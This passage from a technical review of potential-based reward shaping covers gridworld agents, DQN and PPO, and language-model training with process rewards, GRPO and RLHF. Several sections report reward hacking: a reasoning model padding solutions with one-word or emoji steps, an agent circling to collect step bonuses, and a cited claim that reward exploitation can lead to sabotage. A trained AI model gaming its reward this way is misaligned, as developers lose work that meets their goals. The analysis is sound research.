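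The rule doesn't explain why the straight-line potential caused more deaths, because stepping into the lava from a state with potential −0.5 adds 0.5 to the reward under either potential. The straight-line potential probably caused more deaths because it led learners up to the lava, while learners with the shortest-path potential soon found the gap.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 on squares next to the lava. This penalised approaching the lava, but it also added 0.118 to the reward for stepping into it. It penalised entering the gap as well, because the gap is next to the lava. Learning was no faster, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in the lava.

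### The runs that never learned

In the wall task with the narrower view, the straight-line potential slowed learning compared with no shaping (p = 0.002). With the shortest-path potential, the agent learned the task in seven runs. In the other three it never did, and went round in loops until time ran out.

The researchers first suspected that some runs failed because negative potentials give a small reward for standing still, 0.01 per step at a potential of −1. In those runs, an episode that ran out of time had a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77 before discounting, while one that reached the goal had only 2.11 to 2.14. Reaching the goal is still better with discounting, but PPO learns from individual steps and short stretches of experience, not from the discounted return of a whole episode.

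To test this explanation, they raised every non-terminal potential by 1, so that the learner received a small penalty for standing still instead of a reward. Episodes that ran out of time now received less total shaping reward than those that reached the goal. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average score was 0.61, about the same as before. The rewards for standing still therefore can't be the whole explanation.

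The change also weakened the reward for reaching the goal. The shortest path has 12 steps, so the square next to the goal now had a potential of 11/12, and the last step brought a shaping reward of about −0.92. The native reward at the goal is 1 − 0.9n/324 after n steps. In any episode longer than 30 steps, the sum of the two is negative, so a learner that finds the goal after a long search is penalised for its last step.

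Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes, which they didn't test. One is that their program rescales rewards during training. The other involves PPO's critic, a network that estimates the value of each situation. PPO makes an action more likely when the outcome is better than the critic's estimate. In the shaped task, the critic has to learn V − Φ instead of V. Once it has done so, the potentials cancel:

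r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

A potential can therefore affect PPO's learning only while the critic's estimates are wrong. A critic with a narrow view often can't infer the distance to the goal, so it may never learn Φ properly, in which case the shaping rewards keep disturbing the policy.

### Matching a potential to the learner's first guesses

The effect of adding a constant to a potential is easier to work out for a Q-learner. Suppose all its estimates start at Q₀. Its first correction raises the estimate for a move if r + F + γQ₀ is greater than Q₀, or

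r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Müller and Kudenko conclude that good moves should bring a total reward above this threshold and bad moves one below it. If ordinary moves all have the same native reward r, the designer can arrange this by adding the constant r/(1 − γ) − Q₀ to every non-terminal potential. The native reward and the initial estimates then cancel, so the first correction has the same sign as the original shaping reward.

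They tested this on a grid with γ = 0.95 and potentials based on the true distance to the goal. When the only native reward was at the goal, the learner found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched its initial estimates. This held for initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1.

When the task itself gave a reward of −1 for every step, the constant that matched initial estimates of zero was −20. Lowering all the potentials by 20 adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere, including at the time limit. Some runs learned very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. A constant that helps with ordinary moves can mislead the learner about where to end an episode.

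The same approach helped DQN in Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of -1. DQN did best with the matching constant. It also solved the task reliably with no constant, but not with the others. In Cart Pole, where the task itself gives a reward of 1 per step, constants that raised this reward further kept performance close to zero.

The native reward also limits the scale of the potentials. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, all other moves give 0, and the initial estimates are zero. The last step into the goal looks good at first only if 1 − Φ(s) is positive, and any other ending looks bad only if −Φ(s) is negative. The potentials of states where an episode can end must therefore lie between 0 and 1. The corridor's potential of 2 next to the goal was above this range, which is why a greedy learner turned around just before finishing. The negative potentials in the lava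 task were below it.

Even potentials within this range can penalise progress. On a 25 × 25 grid, the goal is 48 steps from the start. If the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.95, a step towards the goal gets a negative shaping reward once the potential exceeds about 0.4, because discounting takes away more than the step adds. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by making the potential grow exponentially.

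Their analysis covers only a Q-learner's first corrections. PPO can still fail when the potentials lie between 0 and 1, the range the shortest-path potentials were in after being increased by 1.

Even the true optimal values may not help PPO. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained it to act as a broker in a simulated market where they could calculate the best trading speed and the value of every state. Using these values as a potential brought no reliable improvement. The policy networks could represent good strategies, since they could learn them from examples, but the critics could not reliably rank similar actions. The potential may not have helped because, in such a random market, much of the change in a state's value comes from chance rather than the broker's action.

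### The learner's own estimates as a potential

A designer who doesn't know the optimal values can use the learner's current estimates instead. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) sets the potential of each state to η times its highest Q-value, so the potential changes as the learner improves. The earlier corridor example used η = 1, and its highest estimates could settle only at half their native values. In general, the fraction is 1/(1 + η).

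Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the estimates settle if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), assuming the estimates are stored in a table and updated exactly. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is only about 0.005. In their tests on 40 Atari games, they used η from 0.5 to 10, far outside the range the proof covers.

A calculation for a simpler learner, which estimates only the value of each state, suggests why large values can work anyway. With V(s) as the current estimate, its correction before multiplication by the learning rate is

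r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = (1 + η)[ r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s) ].

This is the same as learning without shaping, but with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η and the rewards divided by the same factor. With η = 2, the learner behaves as if its learning rate were three times as high and its rewards a third as large. This causes no instability if the learning rate is low enough. The equivalence also means that the potential gives this learner no new information about the task. For a Q-learner, the values shrink but the differences between actions don't, so these differences become larger relative to the values.

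With the best η for each game, DQN scored over 10% higher than without shaping in 21 of the 40 games and lower in 6. The median score across the games rose from 45% to 60% of a human's. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose the best of six settings for each game after seeing the results. With only five runs per setting, some settings would have come out ahead by luck. The researchers also used the same learning rate throughout, so the tests don't show whether changing the learning rate and the size of the rewards would have worked as well.

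A single setting, η ≈ 2, gave the best results across all the games. In a separate test with 20 runs per setting, the method also sped up learning to balance a pendulum, but it did not significantly improve results for a simulated humanoid. Negative values of η made learning worse in all the tests with neural networks.

### Rewards for a learner with limits

All these methods try to keep the native task's best policy, but a learner with little time, memory or computing power may never find that policy. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that the designer should give such a learner whatever reward leads that particular learner to the best results on the native task, which is often different from the reward the designer uses to judge it.

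In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared elsewhere. The bird planned ahead using a model that it learned from experience. When it could plan only a few steps ahead, it often couldn't foresee reaching a worm, and then its plans gave it no direction. An extra reward for actions it hadn't taken recently made it search systematically. At some planning depths, this helped as much as planning two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to find a worm from anywhere, the extra reward no longer helped.

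A potential could also have solved this problem if the designer had known the optimal values, since one step of planning would then have been enough. A potential could not have helped in the next experiment, where the bird could already plan any number of steps ahead. Its limits were that it saw a worm only when it was on the worm's square and couldn't remember where it had already looked. With the native reward alone, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps. With the best extra reward for actions it hadn't taken recently, it ate one every 13 steps. A bird that kept track of where it had looked ate one about every 9 steps.

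Any potential based on what this bird could see would have shifted the value of every plan equally, so it would not have changed the bird's choice of plan. This property protects a learner from bad advice, but it also meant that good advice could not help the bird.

Limited time can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a Q-learner could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. For a learner with 12,000 to 25,000 steps in total, the best reward function strongly favoured eating worms and penalised eating fish, the opposite of the designer's preferences, because too little time was left for fishing to be worthwhile. With 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function favoured fish. A learner with the designer's own reward, adjusted only by the best constant,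 needed about 40,000 steps in total for fishing to be worthwhile.

This comparison doesn't include an informative potential, which might also have taught the learner to fish sooner. For instance, the designer could have given a higher potential to states where the learner carries a worm towards the fish. But Sorg also found that, for some learners, even the best potential does worse than the best unrestricted reward.

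Changing the optimum in this way removes the protection against mistakes. A learner trained with the reward chosen for a 25,000-step lifetime would keep eating worms however long it lived. If the designer misjudges the available time or the learner's abilities, more training may not correct the error. Sorg found his reward functions by simulating whole lifetimes with many candidates and measuring the native return of each. A designer who can't run these simulations has to guess which departures from the native task will help.

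### Learning how much to trust a shaping reward

The learner could instead discover during training whether a shaping reward helps. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give a shaping reward f a weight z that can differ between states and actions, so the total reward is

r(s,a) + z(s,a)f(s,a).

Their program alternates between improving the policy on the total reward and adjusting the weights to increase that policy's native return. To adjust the weights, it has to estimate how changing them would change the policy. In one version, the weights are an extra input to the policy network, so the program can calculate their effect directly. Another version traces their effect through the latest policy update, and a third traces it through all the updates so far.

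Hu and colleagues tested the method on a pole-balancing task of up to 200 steps. When the shaping reward encouraged pushes that straightened the pole, the adjustable weights stayed positive and the learner improved. When the shaping reward penalised these pushes instead, learners that received it directly did badly throughout training, as did learners using DPBA, which turns advice into a changing potential. The method's weights became negative, which turned the bad advice into good advice. In one form of the task, two versions of the method reached about 180 steps, while the version with weights as an input reached only 130.

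When the shaping reward was entirely good or entirely bad, the program learned faster with a single weight for all states than with separate ones. With separate weights, it had to learn more about the shaping reward, which took experience it could otherwise have used to learn the task. Separate weights were better when the shaping reward was good for poles leaning one way and bad for poles leaning the other.

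With no guarantee, the learner has only the program's measurements of how the weights affect the native return. In the pole-balancing task, every fall brought a native reward of −1, so the measurements were informative from the start. But if the only native reward is at a distant goal, the measured return is zero whatever the weights are, and the program can't distinguish good advice from bad until the learner first reaches the goal.

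## Language models as givers and receivers of shaped feedback

A language model can guide a learner that has not yet reached the goal, because the model already has some general knowledge of things like keys, doors and kitchens. Its judgements may be wrong, though, so the way they are included in the reward matters. The way feedback is included in the reward also matters when the language model is itself the learner.

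### A score turned into a potential

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), a language model first splits an instruction into subgoals, such as picking up a key. During training, it reads a short description of the learner's situation and rates from 0 to 1 how close the current subgoal is to completion. That score, multiplied by a constant, is the potential. If the theorem applies, bad scores can slow learning but can't change the best policy.

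However, their formula has a problem when the subgoal changes. For a move from s to s′ while working on subgoal g, the shaping reward is γΦ(s′,g) − Φ(s,g). If the move completes g, the next shaping reward subtracts Φ(s′,g′) for the new subgoal g′, which doesn't cancel the Φ(s′,g) term. Suppose the score is 1 when a subgoal is complete and 0 when the next one begins. The learner then keeps a reward for every subgoal it completes, including unnecessary ones. When Hounwanou and colleagues compared the model's plans for 20 grid-world tasks with human-written ones, the model's plans had an average of 5.3 subgoals with no match in the human version.

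Evaluating the arrival state against the new subgoal, as in γΦ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g), would restore the cancellation, but the potential would then drop from 1 to 0 whenever the learner completed a subgoal. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score would prevent this drop.

Their numerical check also leaves out the rule that final states must have a potential of zero. In a task with three states and γ = 0.9, setting every potential to 1 lowered the best return from 0.90 to 0.71. With a final potential of zero, the best return would have been −0.10. The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but in this task a final potential below about −1.7 would have made it better never to finish.

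The one training experiment gives no evidence about whether shaping speeds up learning, because Hounwanou and colleagues had switched the shaping off. Scoring would have taken about two calls to the language model per step. Over three runs of 30,000 steps in a small DoorKey grid, ordinary PPO succeeded in 28.1% of episodes and the system with the language model in 9.3%. The program also never recognised a completed subgoal, because it looked for phrases like "pick up" while the plans contained many instructions about turning to face walls.

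### A potential learned from pairs of images

A model may find it easier to compare two situations than to put a number on one. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show a vision language model, which accepts both images and text, two pictures of a robot at work and ask which is closer to the goal. They then train a network to give each picture a score r, so that the probability of preferring picture 1 to picture 2 is

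e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

The potential is this score mapped to between 0 and 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1, and is zero in terminal states. Whenever new comparisons change the network, the program recomputes the shaping rewards in its replay buffer so that it doesn't mix old and new potentials.

They tested this on seven simulated robot-arm tasks with five runs each. For comparison, they added the learned score directly to the native reward, using an existing method called RL-VLM-F. Always choosing the first picture would have made 49.5% of the labels correct.

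| Task | Correct labels | Score as a potential | Score as a direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75% | faster than no shaping | similar gain |
| Top burner | 70% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Window | 55% | faster | similar gain |
| Door | 49% | slightly faster | worse than no shaping |
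| Drawer | 48% | slightly faster | worse than no shaping |

Accuracy alone doesn't predict when the direct reward does harm. The reward interfered when the model was 70% accurate and helped when it was 55% accurate, presumably because the effect also depends on which situations the model gets wrong. Some errors were also systematic. In the last four tasks of the table, the model preferred whichever picture came second at least 80% of the time.

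To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision model with a program that gave correct labels at a set rate, and trained 20 learners at each rate on the door task. Learning clearly improved at rates of 60% and above. Below 50%, learners at first fell behind the unshaped ones but later overtook them, even when every label was wrong. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from more varied exploration rather than from the information in the labels.

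### Reward code and its repairs

A language model can also write the reward function as code. This takes less compute because the model doesn't have to judge every state, but the result is usually a collection of bonuses with no guarantee that they leave the task unchanged.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write such functions for PPO learners. One function for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the learner walked in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. At γ = 0.99, stepping forward on every second move forever gives a discounted return of about 1, as much as reaching the goal. Other functions contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. A few gave bonuses too small to matter.

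Their repair method trains a learner for 500 episodes and then checks for warning signs. If the average shaped return is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of episodes succeed, the program tells the language model that the learner may be collecting bonuses without finishing. The model then rewrites the code, up to three times. Success rates over ten runs were:

| Task | No shaping | First version | After repairs | Written by people |
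|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two tasks, even the repaired code was worse than no shaping. The gains in the first two don't come only from the repairs, because the repair prompts also listed common mistakes. With that list and the raw results, but no specific warnings, success was 87.6% in DoorKey and 70.7% in KeyCorridor. With the raw results alone, it was 68.6% and 11.5%. Wang and colleagues then gave the models the same list and a full description of the environment before they wrote the first version. Across three language models and two tasks, repairs to this code changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant after correction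 for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from warning the models in advance.

The check can also mislead. Two simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The program therefore reported reward hacking every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. Even a reward function that passes the check may contain a harmful loop that the learner finds later.

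### Paying a language model for progress

When a language model is the learner, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. An action adds either a token (a word or part of one) or a whole reasoning step. The native reward often arrives only at the end, as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is usually not discounted. To give feedback sooner, developers can add a process reward model, a network that scores each step.

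Adding up those scores repeats the mistake from the corridor example. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used the summed scores to train a small model on competition mathematics. Because unnecessary steps also received positive scores, the model learned to pad its solutions with them, and eventually wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. One such solution earned a total reward of about 146, while a correct answer earned 1. The model ended up less accurate than one trained on correctness alone.

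Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so no step gets a positive reward. "Delta" rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the scores in the middle cancel and padding can't raise the total without limit. Both made training more stable. But Delta doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a score left at either end of the sum can still depend on the answer.

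A reward for progress is better justified if the reward for each step is the change in p, the chance of eventually answering correctly. Suppose p starts at 0.3, rises to 0.5, falls to 0.4, and then becomes 1 when the answer turns out to be correct. The rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.7. For any answer to this prompt, the total is the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the starting value of 0.3. A step that leaves p unchanged gets no reward.

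Replacing the final reward with these step rewards is exactly equivalent to keeping it and adding potential-based shaping with Φ = p. The last step reward of 0.6 is the final reward of 1 minus 0.4, because the potential drops from 0.4 to 0. If the developer adds the step rewards to the final reward instead, they amount to a second copy of it minus a constant, which is just as harmless.

The potential of the final text needs the same care as that of the last state in an episode. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, uses a score for reasoning quality as the potential and sets it to zero for the prompt, so the shaping rewards add up to the finished answer's score. This gives the model a bonus for reasoning that looks good, which can change which answer is best unless the developer restricts the bonus, for instance to correct answers.

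*SHAPE* (2026) also bases its step rewards on potentials, but it uses a discount factor that depends on length. If the task itself has no discounting, a step with factor γₖ leaves a penalty of (1 − γₖ) times the next potential. This penalty discourages long-winded reasoning, as intended, but it also means the theorem no longer guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

### Crediting each step separately

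The sums above cancel only if a training method credits each step with all the rewards that follow. Many methods credit a step mainly with its own reward.

This makes no difference on average if p is accurate for the model's current behaviour. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, in that case, a token has a positive advantage exactly when it raises the chance of success. Ordinary training on outcomes with an accurate critic already rewards progress in this sense, so a separate reward for it adds no information.

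Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measure progress by the success of a different model, the prover. They estimate how often the prover would correctly finish the partial solution from before a step and the one from after it. A very strong prover is no use because it recovers from almost any bad step, and neither is a very weak one, because it fails even after a good step.

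One kind of prover takes K attempts by the learner's own model and keeps the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. If a good step raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, a prover with K = 4 sees its chance of success rise from 0.34 to 0.76, so the step stands out more than with a single attempt. With K = 32, the chance rises only from 0.97 to almost 1.

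In training, Setlur and colleagues give each step an effective reward of

Q(s,a) + αA(s,a),

where Q is the learner's own chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance, and α is a weight. Two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, became over 7% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller one reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. Sampling solutions to train the network that predicts the prover's progress comes on top of this. The weaker of two provers worked best for both models.

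This faster learning gives up the guarantee. Suppose a learner always solves a problem by an unusual method whose first step lowers the prover's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. Another first step raises it to 0.9, but the learner can't yet finish from there. The effective rewards are 1 − 0.3α and 0.4α, so if α is above about 1.43, training pushes the learner away from the method that works. If the learner also received credit for all later progress, the totals would be 1 + 0.5α and −0.5α, and the working method would have the higher total for any positive α.

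*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) lets the developer choose how much later progress counts toward an action's credit. It trains a network to predict an agent's chance of success, then credits each action with the change it makes in that prediction plus the changes that follow, multiplying a change l steps later by λˡ. Suppose an action raises the prediction from 0.3 to 0.8, but the next one ends in failure. With λ = 1, the first action's credit is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting prediction. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.1, and with λ = 0 it is 0.5. A low λ reduces noise from later events, but it also lets an action keep credit for an inaccurate rise in the prediction.

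### Normalising rewards within a group

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model writes a group of several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If GRPO compares whole answers, a correct potential has no effect, because every answer to a prompt receives the same shaping total. Feedback on steps can help only if the method treats the steps separately, but dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can then magnify tiny rewards.

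*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household game that gives a reward of 10 for completing a task. The model also had to predict features of its next observation, and at each step it received 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. These rewards telescope to at most 0.1 per episode, which looks negligible beside 10, but the theorem doesn't cover them because the potential depends on the model's own predictions.

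Early in training, all attempts at a task often fail, so most of the differences in reward within a group come from the shaping rewards. Suppose two steps receive −0.1 and 0.1. Dividing by their standard deviation, 0.1, turns these into −1 and 1. Rewards ten times smaller would give the same result.

All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up in situations they could predict perfectly and completed no tasks. Shrinking the rewards tenfold didn't help. For a model with 4 billion parameters, success rates near the end of single training runs were:

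| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | subtract average, divide | 49.5% |
| Yes | subtract average, divide | 1.0% |
| Yes | the same, but ignore groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Yes | subtract average only | 51.6% |
| No | subtract average only | 52.6% |

Without the division, the reward did no harm, but it didn't help either.

A reward can cause this collapse even when it leaves the right behaviour optimal. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a model on school mathematics with a length penalty of up to 0.3. The longest correct answer still earned 0.7, and no wrong answer earned more than 0, so an optimal policy under the penalty still answers correctly whenever it can. But in a group of wrong answers, the shortest has the highest reward, and the division turns its small lead into a strong signal. After 40 updates, average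 accuracy over four runs had dropped from about 0.72 to 0.08, and the final answers were only a few tokens long.

When Yu ignored groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, accuracy rose to 0.754. When Yu ignored groups only if all their shaped rewards were equal, accuracy was 0.040, because wrong answers nearly always differ in length, so all-wrong groups were rarely ignored. Removing the division kept accuracy at 0.718 in a single run with no groups ignored.

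The theorem on potentials compares expected returns, but GRPO doesn't simply maximise these. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that dividing by each group's standard deviation weights prompts differently, so the updates generally don't follow the gradient of expected reward. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model for using a tool if a trial answer is correct afterwards but wasn't before, which is a difference of potentials. Because GRPO normalises the result, the paper presents the theorem as support for the form of the reward rather than as a guarantee for the whole method.

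### Dividing a human-preference score among tokens

In training from human feedback, a reward model usually gives one score to a complete answer. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing that score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token contributed to the model's calculation. The reward model already produces these weights, so the method adds almost no computation. Training was faster and more stable in three tests, including one on dialogue.

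The shares add up to the original score, so complete answers keep their ranking. Chan and colleagues also present the shares as differences of potentials, but a true potential can depend only on the text so far, and theirs uses the score and attention weights of the finished text.

This matters because PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards. Suppose the model has written one token and can finish in two ways. One finish scores 0.8, with 10% of the attention on the first token, which leaves 0.72 for the later tokens. The other scores 1.0, with 50% on the first token, which leaves 0.5. If the model receives only the divided rewards, PPO favours the first finish, even though its complete answer scores lower.

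*SCAR* (2025) argues that attention weights are only a rough guide to importance and uses Shapley values instead. A segment's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all orders in which the segments could be added. Suppose segment A alone scores 0.2, segment B alone scores 0.4, and both together score 1. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4, and B's is 0.6.

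*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) combines these shares with the original final reward and states a policy-invariance theorem for the mixture. Shapley values divide a score more fairly, but an early segment's share still depends on what comes later, so the problem with PPO remains.

### Faithful to a flawed reward

Even if potential-based shaping perfectly preserved the optimal policy, that policy would be optimal for the reward model, not necessarily for the people whose preferences the model predicts. If the reward model overrates long answers, they will still rank highest after shaping.

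Automatic checkers have gaps too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, counts correct answers reached through faulty logic as a form of reward hacking. A checker that reads only the final answer gives such a solution a reward of 1, the same as a correct solution with sound reasoning. Potential-based shaping keeps the two tied, even if the potential can recognise sound reasoning. To break the tie, the developer would have to deliberately use a reward that changes which policies are best.

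The robot-arm tests give a measured example of the harm that errors in a learned reward can do. RL-VLM-F is meant for tasks that have no reward of their own, where its learned score would be the native reward. Müller and Kudenko added the true reward to this score, but it still interfered with learning in three of the five tasks with better-than-chance labels. The same kind of score was harmless when used as a potential beside the true reward. But if the learned score had been the only reward, adding a potential would have preserved any mistakes in that score.

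*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that models that learn to exploit their training rewards may also go on to worse behaviour beyond the task, such as sabotage.

Random checker errors are less dangerous than consistent ones. Yu reversed the checker's verdict on a random 5% or 15% of answers and measured accuracies of 0.745 and 0.756, respectively, in single runs, about the same as with a perfect checker. With 15% of verdicts reversed, a correct answer still receives 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15, before the length penalty. The model can't exploit these errors because it can't predict them. But if the checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, that kind gets full reward, and faster learning may only help the model find it sooner.
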